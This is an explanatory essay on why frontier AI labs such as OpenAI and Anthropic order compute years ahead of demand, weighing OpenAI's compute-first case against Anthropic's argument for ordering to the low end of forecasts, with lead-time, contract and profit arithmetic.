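# Buying Compute Ahead of Demand: The Case for and Against Early, Large Investment at Frontier AI Labs

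## Why AI labs must order compute years in advance

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Their largest expense is compute, the computing capacity (mainly AI chips in data centers) they use to build their models and run them for customers. The research institute Epoch AI puts compute at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists (*What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026).

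Labs can't get compute on this scale at short notice because someone has to find a site, secure electricity, put up buildings and fill them with chips, nearly all of which come from one manufacturer in Taiwan. That usually takes one to two years or more, so a lab has to decide how much compute to order long before it knows how much it can sell. A lab that orders too little turns customers away and trains weaker models than its rivals do, while one that orders too much pays for machines that earn nothing.

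The compute-first strategy is to order compute for the demand that an exponential trend predicts, before that demand exists. Its supporters expect AI capability and revenue to keep growing exponentially, and they think the labs that order earliest and most will benefit most. Others accept the trend but advise ordering less, because a forecast that is wrong by one year can bankrupt the buyer. Critics of the whole build-out think the industry is building far more than anyone will pay to use.

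### Chips, gigawatts and dollars

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, but Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has Trainium. One chip may do more than twice the work of another, so instead of just counting chips, Epoch AI converts every fleet into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022. According to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

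The industry mostly measures compute in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, which Quartz (2026) compares to the output of a large nuclear power plant. A rack of 72 current Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, so a gigawatt can power at most about 700,000 chips, and fewer once cooling is included. The unit is popular partly because electricity limits where anyone can build, and partly because it converts easily into money, because the power drawn per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat for years. However, it understates growth in computing power, since each generation of chips does more work per watt.

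Epoch AI estimates in *The finances of AI* that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, or about $8.5 billion a year in total for an owner when the upfront cost is spread over the life of the equipment. Renting costs more. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW during 2025, and it reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year. If its capacity grew steadily, OpenAI paid about $13 billion per gigawatt for the year, and presumably a good part of the difference is the cloud companies' margin.

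A lab uses its compute for training, which builds models, and for inference, which runs finished models for users and earns the revenue. Most accounts group research experiments, the smaller runs that show a lab what is worth training at full size, with training. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, and that in 2024 experiments used more of its research compute than final training runs did. Epoch AI also estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. By these estimates, half or more of the compute a lab orders earns nothing in the year it runs and pays off only if the next model sells.

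### From order to use

Lead time is the delay between ordering compute and being able to use it. It depends on how much one wants. Small users can rent chips that already exist, while a large enough order forces somebody to build a data center, then a power plant, and eventually a chip factory. Epoch AI drew up estimates for each stage in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*:

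| What the order requires | Size of the lab's investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting existing chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data center | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
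| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Building a data center starts with choosing a site, mostly for its electricity supply. Developers go to places such as Texas, where natural gas is plentiful and permits are easy to get. They often run the site on its own gas turbines first and connect to the grid later, as OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, planned to do. The largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

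Data center construction overlaps with other preparations, and its length varies widely. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI puts construction of the Abilene data center at around two years and its cost at $32 billion. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years, whereas Meta expects to finish its Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after starting. Across the sites that Epoch AI tracks by satellite, the time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Large sites have several buildings, so some capacity usually becomes available before the rest.

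By 2026, chips had become the tightest constraint. The think tank CNAS (2026) quotes the chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, as saying that TSMC's output of silicon wafers, not electricity, is holding the industry back. TSMC can't expand quickly because the lithography machines it needs come from a single Dutch firm and take 12 to 18 months to arrive. It also has reason not to expand quickly, because chipmaking has a long record of booms and busts, and manufacturers remember being stuck with factories they built for demand that went away.

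Signing with a cloud company shifts these delays to the provider but does not remove them. Quartz (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had agreed with Google and Broadcom, which helps design Google's chips, on about 3.5 GW of capacity, with delivery starting in 2027.

When Epoch AI published its table in 2025, it predicted that lead times would soon slow the growth of compute, with about a year of extra delay for each tenfold increase. Its estimates of the delays look right, but growth had not slowed by late 2026. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year when the table was published. In *Data Insights*, Epoch AI now puts that growth at threefold a year, and Anthropic's at fourfold. The prediction assumed that investors would wait to see what one stage earned before paying for the next, but the labs mostly ordered the next stage while the last was still under construction.

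### Who owns the machines and who carries the risk

The simplest arrangement is for a lab to own all its compute, as Google and Meta largely do. Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An owner keeps all the income from its chips but bears the whole loss if demand falls short or the chips become outdated quickly. For leading chips, the median time from release to the last frontier model trained on them is 3.9 years.

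OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Anthropic had to describe its contracts in the prospectus for its share sale, so they are the best public examples of how labs rent compute.

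Most of a lab's compute comes through long cloud contracts. The lab makes a "commitment" to spend a minimum amount over many years, and it owes that amount whether or not it uses the capacity. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's contracts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon run to 2033 or 2036, and it can leave only if the supplier seriously breaks the contract and fails to put it right. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays only as the supplier delivers the capacity. The cloud company therefore takes the risk of building late or over budget, and the lab takes the risk that demand falls short. If demand falls so short that the lab can't pay, the cloud company bears the loss. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic, so they would lose on that investment as well.

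Leasing brings in a third party that owns the machines. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a deal in which investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo lent $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. The chip designer Broadcom backs $30 billion of it, so Broadcom would bear most of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying. Anthropic has begun to lease data centers in a similar way, with partners who find the land and power and manage the site, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Some of the program's power agreements last 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases, so a lab that signs both is betting on several generations of chips that nobody has designed yet.

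Short-term rental puts more of the risk on the chips' owner. A cloud customer can book hundreds or a few thousand chips for some weeks, but that is far too few for a lab that needs a million. The closest equivalent at full scale is Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which now owns xAI and its data centers. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. The two companies have since enlarged the deal and added a first period, ending in early 2027, in which neither can cancel. After that, Anthropic can leave if demand falls, but SpaceX, which trains competing models, can also take the capacity back. A lab that relies on short terms also pays the going price, and rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

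A headline total is hard to interpret without knowing which contracts it includes. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the largest such total for Anthropic. By contrast, many of the lab's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

### How labs came to bet on compute

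The strategy of buying compute early is older than the products that now pay for it. In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, reported in "AI and Compute" that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. In March 2019 Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". Drawing on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he argued that general methods that exploit growing computation end up beating methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge. That July Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider, which gave the lab a supplier with far more money than it had.

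In January 2020, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues including Amodei, turned a trend into something a lab could plan with. A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's prediction error and the compute, data and parameters (adjustable numbers) used to train it. According to the paper, each time a lab multiplies these inputs by a given factor, the error falls by a predictable percentage, over a very wide range of sizes. A lab can therefore train a series of small models, extend the trend, and forecast how well a model a hundred times larger will predict text before paying for it. The law predicts only the error, not what the model will be able to do or what anyone will pay for it, and each further improvement of the same size costs several times more than the last. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International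 AI Safety Report* that larger initial training runs continue to improve models, although a growing part of the progress comes from techniques that developers apply afterwards.

OpenAI acted on the paper within months. GPT-3, which it released in 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor. Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish left and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021, so the two labs whose compute orders now test the strategy at the largest scale both learned it at OpenAI. Microsoft put billions more into OpenAI in January 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. Investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried in early 2024 to raise as much as $7 trillion for chips and data centers. In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend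 $500 billion on American data centers for OpenAI over four years. OpenAI's 2024 revenue was reportedly about $3.7 billion.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), it estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most compute together probably used under half. For now, a lab can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the supply, but it can't do so indefinitely. If the top two labs together held 20% and grew a third faster than the total, they would hold about 80% within five years.

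OpenAI's own figures illustrate how much money can depend on a single order. Its capacity roughly tripled two years in a row, reaching 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. It would reach 17 GW at the end of 2027 if it tripled in each of the next two years, but less than 8 GW if it only doubled each year. At an owner's cost of $8.5 billion per gigawatt, the difference comes to about $80 billion a year. OpenAI's internal forecast is between the two, in the low double digits of gigawatts. Every frontier lab faces some version of this choice each year, because it must decide how much compute to order for two years ahead before it knows its revenue.

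## The case for building early

OpenAI has argued for the compute-first strategy more openly than any other lab, mostly through its chief executive, Sam Altman, its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. All three were raising money for the purchases they described, so they had a reason to make the case sound strong. Their statements add up to an argument with five steps:

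1. Capability rises predictably with compute. Brockman said in November 2025 that there was "no bend in the scaling laws", according to Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*.
2. The value of AI rises faster than its capability. Altman makes this claim in *Three Observations* (2025), a short essay on the economics of AI, and concludes that he sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".
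3. Capacity limits sales. In a blog post of September 2025, Altman called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue".
4. Capacity takes years to arrive. Labs have to commit to it "years in advance", wrote Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*.
5. A lab that waits for demand before it orders will therefore always be short.

In April 2026 OpenAI used this argument against its main rival, Anthropic, in a memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim reviewed the memo in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Anthropic had ordered less compute and called this responsible. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, the caution "looks less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive".

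### From compute to value

Altman's essay starts by claiming that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. As with the scaling laws, each equal gain in intelligence then requires multiplying those resources by a fixed factor, such as ten. That alone would be a reason to stop spending at some point, so the case for spending more rests on Altman's further claim that the value of each equal gain grows "super-exponentially".

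Suppose each step costs ten times as much as the last. If it also brings more than ten times the value, each step earns a higher return than the one before, and a lab should take the next as soon as it can raise the money. If it brings only five times the value, the return on each dollar halves at every step. Super-exponential growth means that the multiplier on value keeps rising, so it must eventually pass ten. Altman gives no measurement of it, though, and an investor would want to know whether it has passed ten yet. He is also writing about value to society, and a lab collects only part of that. In the same essay he compares AI with the transistor, whose benefits have spread so widely that people rarely think about the companies that make transistors.

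Brockman's claim about revenue is more modest. He told Goldman that with ten times the compute OpenAI might not have ten times the revenue, "but I don't think we would be that far". This implies slightly diminishing returns, which a business can accept as long as each dollar of compute still brings in comfortably more than a dollar.

Altman also observes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and that lower prices lead to much more use. Cheaper AI needs fewer chips for the same work, which complicates the argument for buying more of them. If all AI work became ten times cheaper in a year, the amount of work would have to grow thirtyfold for compute demand to triple. Kim cites data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. Its volume of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) rose about fifteenfold in the year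 to April 2026. With a tenfold fall in cost, that growth would have required only one and a half times the compute. But chips became scarcer and more expensive that spring, presumably because people were moving to newer models that use more compute per token. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, appeals to the Jevons paradox, the observation that greater efficiency can raise total consumption by making more uses worthwhile.

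### Signs of a shortage

Friar argues that capacity limits sales, citing the growth of OpenAI's compute and revenue, which both rose about tenfold between 2023 and 2025. She adds that more compute in those years would have brought customers and revenue faster. However, the two would also have risen together if revenue had come first and paid for the compute. More direct evidence comes from what OpenAI gave up for lack of compute.

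When its new image generator went viral in March 2025, OpenAI took compute away from research to keep it running. Brockman later called this "sacrificing the future for the present" in a company video quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. In November 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was holding back features and models because it lacked capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025). In 2026 OpenAI cancelled its video app, Sora. Brockman explained in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company lacked the compute to do everything and had to drop lower priorities.

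OpenAI was clearly short of compute, but that doesn't mean it was losing much revenue. Days after the Sora app came out, Altman wrote on his blog that people were generating far more video than expected and that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money" from it. People will ask for more of almost anything that costs them little, so heavy use of a cheap product is weak evidence of lost sales.

Anthropic's experience in early 2026 is better evidence, since about 80% of its revenue came from businesses. Its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April. Ghaffary's *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* reports that Anthropic struggled at times to keep its services online during the surge. OpenAI told its investors that compute had become "a product constraint". Since Anthropic's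 run-rate revenue still grew this much, the shortage may have slowed its sales growth but did not stop it.

### The lead-time arithmetic

Lead times are long even when buyer and supplier are both in a hurry. OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent with Nvidia in September 2025 for at least 10 GW of capacity, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026.

Suppose demand triples every year and compute takes two years to arrive. By then demand has grown ninefold, so a lab that ordered just enough to meet demand at the time can serve only one ninth of it. If the lab places a new order every year to match current demand, it will still serve only one ninth, because each delivery matches the demand of two years earlier. The amount of demand it can't serve will triple every year.

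If demand grows by a factor of *g* each year and the lead time is *L* years, an order for *k* times today's demand covers *k*/*g*^*L* of demand at delivery. Each extra year of lead time divides that share by *g*. If demand triples every year, an order that matches today's demand covers a third of demand if it arrives after one year, and one twenty-seventh if it arrives after three.

To cover all of its demand in two years, the lab has to order nine times as much as it can sell today. The same formula gives the result if the forecast is wrong:

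| What demand does each year | Demand after two years (today = 1) | A lab that ordered 1 | A lab that ordered 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 1 | covers all demand | uses 11% of its capacity |
| Doubles | 4 | covers 25% of demand | uses 44% of its capacity |
| Triples | 9 | covers 11% of demand | uses all of its capacity |
| Quadruples | 16 | covers 6% of demand | uses all of it and covers 56% of demand |

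No frontier lab orders only for today's demand, so the arithmetic proves less than it seems to. In its memo, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic would go from 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 to 7 or 8 GW at the end of 2027, at least a fivefold increase. If OpenAI's own "low double digits" of gigawatts means 12, it planned to grow a little over sixfold in the same two years. If each had started with just enough compute and demand had tripled twice, Anthropic would have covered a little over half of its demand and OpenAI about 70%. Both labs were ordering for future growth, but they differed over how fast it would be.

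Overestimating the trend costs less if demand is only late. If demand doubles each year instead of tripling, it catches up with a ninefold order about 14 months after delivery. The lab would notice the slowdown after one year and could skip ordering more for the third year, when demand would be eight times today's and it would already have capacity for nine. A lab can also give researchers the machines it doesn't need for customers. OpenAI did the reverse in March 2025, moving machines from research to customers. Neither step brings in cash to cover the lab's payments, and if demand stays flat, the capacity never fills.

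Whether a lab should order ninefold depends on how likely fast growth is. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kim that OpenAI estimates future demand from the capability it expects its models to have in 6, 12 and 18 months. This method can anticipate a jump in demand that past sales would not predict, such as the one that followed the improvement of coding agents at the end of 2025. But a very large data center takes two to three years to build, so the biggest orders depend on guesses about models more than 18 months away.

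Brockman also thinks most of the demand has yet to appear. In June 2026 he put the number of people using AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, at 10 to 20 million, compared with about a billion ChatGPT users, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. If even a fifth of ChatGPT's users adopted agents, the number of agent users would grow at least tenfold. How soon that happens and how many of them would pay matter as much as the number of potential users.

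Finally, the choice depends on whether having too little compute is worse than having too much. Altman wrote in November 2025 that having too little was a "more significant and more likely" risk for OpenAI. He was both predicting high demand and judging that a shortage would do more harm than idle machines. OpenAI was acting on this belief, spending almost $100 billion on backup capacity for demand it had not foreseen (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*).

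### Capacity as a commitment

A lab might also gain from building early because its capacity could deter rivals. In "Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing" (1977), Michael Spence showed that an established firm can keep newcomers away by holding more capacity than it currently needs. If a newcomer appears, the firm can raise its output and push the price below what the newcomer needs to survive.

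"The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence" (Avinash Dixit, 1980) points out a weakness in this account. If flooding the market would also hurt the established firm, a newcomer will ignore the threat because the firm wouldn't carry it out. In Dixit's model, the threat is believable because the firm has already paid for its capacity and can't get the money back. The firm then counts only running costs when it decides how much to sell, so it wants to sell a lot.

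For example, suppose the price of a product is 100 minus the total number of units sold. Each unit takes 30 of capacity and 10 of running costs, and a newcomer also pays a one-time 200 to enter. If neither the established firm nor the newcomer has built ahead, each chooses to sell 20 units at a price of 60. The newcomer earns 20 × (60 − 40) = 400, more than the 200 entry cost, so it enters. But if the established firm has already built capacity for 40 units, each sale up to that limit costs it only 10 more, so it will use all 40 whether or not the newcomer enters. The newcomer's best response is to sell 10 units at a price of 50, which would earn it only 100, so it stays out. The established firm then sells 40 units at 60 and earns 800, twice the 400 it would have earned by sharing the market.

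OpenAI's executives don't cite this theory, but labs' long contracts fit it well in one respect. A lab that owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the compute does better to sell cheaply than to leave machines idle. In its memo, OpenAI argued that more compute lets it offer its tools to hundreds of millions of people, "instead of passing the costs of short-sightedness on compute to customers". According to Quartz, it also described infrastructure as self-reinforcing, because better models and hardware make each token cheaper and the savings pay for improvements that attract more customers. At a June 2026 event, Brockman suggested that if the leading labs' models keep improving quickly and roughly in step, the lab with the most compute will win.

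Deterrence works only if the rival has to build its own capacity and the established firm cannot use its capacity for anything else. Both conditions hold only partly in AI. Within six weeks of OpenAI's memo, Anthropic made a deal with SpaceX for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and a full year's rent is more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. A rival that had ordered too little was therefore able to cover part of its shortage within weeks by renting. SpaceX chose to rent out the capacity even though it trains competing models. Because a lab can rent out spare chips, it has less reason to use them to flood the market, which weakens the threat that deterrence relies on.

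Renting compute has a cost. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic may be paying well above the normal price. PitchBook (2026) estimates that if SpaceX used its right to cancel, an emergency move to other data centers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. But a lab in Anthropic's position can also get new capacity without paying upfront, because outside investors lend against its promise to pay.

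The evidence so far suggests that OpenAI's early lead prompted Anthropic to order more compute. Anthropic's agreements would take it from about 2 GW at the start of 2026 to more than 30 GW by the end of the decade, according to 22V Research (2026). OpenAI told investors in April that it was planning for 30 GW by 2030.

Deterrence could work better in the future. Anthropic got Colossus 1 because a competing lab chose to rent it out, and the next lab that runs short may not find a willing one. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing faster than the industry, less compute will be left for others to rent, and chip factories can't expand quickly. A lab that has already reserved its supply would then have compute that its rivals could not buy at any reasonable price. That would hurt newcomers and smaller labs most, since Anthropic has also reserved supply.

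### Models that help build their successors

Altman gave another reason for building early in "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025). He wrote that perhaps the most significant thing about advanced AI is that researchers can use it to do AI research faster. He called the current state "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. If a lab uses compute to run models that help improve the next ones, then having more compute this year will also give it better models to work with next year.

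OpenAI has published examples of this on a modest scale. Friar's *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, helped rewrite the software that serves the company's models to customers. This cut the cost of serving them by 20%, so the same machines could do 25% more work. The model also helped improve a technique for generating text faster, which raised efficiency by more than 15%. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said that OpenAI had used its models to design Jalapeño, its first chip for running models. With a month left before a deadline, the engineers let the model keep finding improvements without stopping to study each one. When they later reviewed the improvements, they found many that were on their own list but that they would never have had time to reach.

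Anthropic agrees with OpenAI on this point. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic presents "closing the loop", or having its models build better ones, as the core of its business plan in its filing for a share sale. It warns that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed.

These gains do not necessarily favor the lab that orders first. Software that gets 25% more work out of the same machines also lets a lab order fewer of them, unless use grows to fill the difference. Steady compounding does not widen a lead in percentage terms either. If two labs each improve by 20% every half year and one starts half a year earlier, it stays 20% ahead. Its percentage lead grows only if better models speed up improvement, so that the leader improves by, say, 25% while the other still improves by 20%. Altman raises this possibility in his essay when he imagines a decade's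 worth of research done in a year or a month. OpenAI's published savings are real, but they are one-time gains and can't show whether the pace of improvement is rising.

Rules could also slow the process. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. It would also make a lab wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will pace itself this way only if the whole industry does. It will, however, let outside evaluators work inside the company.

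A 90-day wait is short compared with the two years it takes to get compute, but it matters more compared with the time between models. If a lab could build a much stronger model every four months, a 90-day wait after each one could stretch the cycle to seven months. The lab that reached the threshold first would have to wait first, which would give others time to catch up. It would keep paying for its research machines during the wait, although it could use some of them to serve customers as long as compute was scarce. A government order to stop a training run would do more damage, because the lab could not know how long the delay would last.

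Something other than compute may be limiting the pace of development. Brockman told Stratechery in September 2026 that safety, security and alignment (making models act as people intend) were "becoming almost the bottleneck to development". He also said that much of the compute behind Astra, which OpenAI was then releasing, had gone into safety and alignment, so more compute might ease that bottleneck too.

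### From "the ballgame" to "credible demand"

OpenAI's description of its own strategy changed during 2026. In September 2025 Altman wanted a "factory" that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. That is 52 GW a year, which would cost about $2 trillion at Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of building a data center. The April memo had a similar tone. But in July 2026 Friar wrote that "the objective is not to build the most infrastructure" but to deploy the right capacity at the right time, "against credible demand". Before investing, she wrote, OpenAI looks at factors including user growth, commitments from business customers, how fully it is using its machines, and revenue. Her August essay is mostly about getting more out of each machine and keeping a choice of suppliers to limit OpenAI's costs.

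The change is partly one of emphasis. Friar had already written in January that OpenAI committed its money in stages, "against real demand signals", and that capacity sometimes ran ahead of use and sometimes fell behind. OpenAI's compute target also grew, from the $600 billion it gave investors in February to $856 billion in a July presentation, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

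Most of the evidence on Friar's list measures existing demand, but with a two-year lead time, an order also has to cover growth. If demand doubles each year, the lab should order four times what it sells today, and if demand triples each year, nine times. OpenAI must therefore also be counting growth that it expects but can't yet see. Friar doesn't give the growth rate that OpenAI treats as credible.

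## The case for ordering less than the trend predicts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's executives expect AI to improve at about the same pace, but Amodei argues that a lab should order less compute than it would need if it kept growing at its current rate. Even if the technology meets every expectation, customers may start paying a year or two later than the lab planned, and by then the lab may have run out of money.

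Amodei set out this view in two interviews. At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025, he said he felt "really solid" about the technology but feared that a small error in timing could badly hurt some companies, according to the newsletter Sources, in *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had him work through the numbers in the interview *We are near the end of the exponential*. Amodei had an interest of his own, because when he accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing" (gambling recklessly), Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for investors and had just hired lawyers to prepare a share sale.

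### The cone of uncertainty

Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for three years, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024, and between $8 billion and $10 billion by the end of 2025. Amodei told the DealBook audience that he did not know whether the next year would bring $20 billion or $50 billion. He uses "cone of uncertainty" for the widening range of revenue that a lab might have when the compute it orders today arrives.

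The range widens quickly because growth compounds. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, says that very small changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to very different outcomes one to two years out, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026). A company growing about 21% a month grows tenfold in a year, and one growing about 14% a month grows fivefold. If they start at the same size, the faster one is only 6% larger after a month, but it is twice as large after a year and four times as large after two.

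Amodei's range widens in the same way. Revenue that starts at $10 billion and either doubles or quintuples each year will be between $20 billion and $50 billion after one year, and between $40 billion and $250 billion after two. Since data centers take one to two years to build, Anthropic had to choose its compute for 2027 when its revenue could fall anywhere in roughly that second range.

Anthropic orders compute for the low end of possible outcomes. Amodei wants to be sure the company can pay for it even in the 10th-percentile scenario, one so poor that there is only a one in ten chance of a worse one. *Anthropic CEO weighs in on AI bubble talk and risk-taking among competitors* (Perez, 2025) reports that he is also conservative about how much value old chips will keep as faster and cheaper ones come out. Anthropic's revenue and usage went on to grow 80-fold on an annualized basis in the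 first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

Amodei thinks Anthropic can rely on its revenue more than a consumer company can, because businesses are less fickle than individuals. Businesses may be less fickle, but many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. Rao describes another partial safeguard in the interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Anthropic can move the same machines between building models, speeding up its own work and serving customers, although only serving customers brings in cash.

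Ordering for the low end can still mean ordering a great deal. Amodei told Patel that by "responsible" he meant careful planning more than a small total, and that some rivals seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* reports that Anthropic plans 10 GW or more over the next few years, compared with more than 30 GW in the deals OpenAI announced in 2025. Amodei accepts in principle deals in which a chip supplier invests in a lab that then buys its chips, and Anthropic has made some, but he objects to stacking them until a lab needs $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028 to meet its payments.

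### The trillion-dollar order

Amodei's main example starts from Anthropic's revenue of about $10 billion a year at the beginning of 2026. If revenue kept growing tenfold each year, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A lab that trusted the trend could order $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027. Because it would have to commit for about five years, the order would come to $5 trillion.

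Now suppose that revenue reaches only $800 billion. The lab is short by $200 billion in the first year alone, and Amodei says there is "no hedge on earth" that could save it. Slower growth leaves a much larger hole:

| What happens to revenue | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against a bill of $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold in both years | $1 trillion | none |
| Falls somewhat short of that | $800 billion | $200 billion |
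| Grows fivefold in both years | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Follows the tenfold trend, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

A lab whose revenue grew fivefold two years in a row, from $10 billion to $250 billion, would be one of the fastest-growing companies in history, but it would still owe four times its revenue.

The fivefold case supports the argument better than the $800 billion case. A lab that reached 80% of its forecast would fail only if it had planned to spend all its revenue on compute. If it had ordered $600 billion of compute a year instead of $1 trillion, it would easily survive on revenue of $800 billion, but revenue of $250 billion would still ruin it.

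Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, objects that buying too much compute ruins a lab only if it can't resell the compute at the same price or better. Resale is possible, since SpaceX rented out a whole data center to Anthropic, but how much it helps depends on why revenue fell short. If customers left for a rival's better model, the rival will want the machines. But if businesses everywhere are slow to adopt AI, which is Amodei's main worry, all the labs will have spare machines at once and nobody will pay full price for them.

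Mowshowitz also doubts that a lab could place such an order, since suppliers might not trust its credit and its investors might refuse. The financing of Anthropic's much smaller chip leases supports this doubt. Epoch AI explains that lenders would ordinarily charge a young company more, because they have little evidence of how it would cope with changes in technology or competition. Backing from Broadcom and Google made the debt cheaper, and an order worth trillions would need backers willing to absorb losses on that scale.

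### What profit says about the forecast

Fortune reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had told investors it expected to break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI. Patel found this odd and asked why Anthropic wouldn't reinvest everything if its AI became extremely capable around then.

Amodei answered with a simplified model of a lab that has ordered $100 billion of compute for the year. The lab plans to use half for training and half for inference, and the $50 billion of inference supports $150 billion of revenue. Its gross margin is two-thirds, since the direct cost of serving customers is a third of revenue. After paying for all its compute, the lab makes a profit of $50 billion.

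By the time the year starts, the lab can't change its compute bill. Demand decides how much of the compute goes to customers, and research gets the rest:

| Demand | Compute for customers | Compute left for training | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | 0 |
| $150 billion (as forecast) | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
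| $225 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion |

Amodei concludes that a lab makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates demand. But a lab with a perfect forecast also makes a profit, as he says later in the interview. In this example, the lab makes more than $50 billion in profit only if demand exceeds the forecast, and it loses money only if demand falls more than a third short of the forecast.

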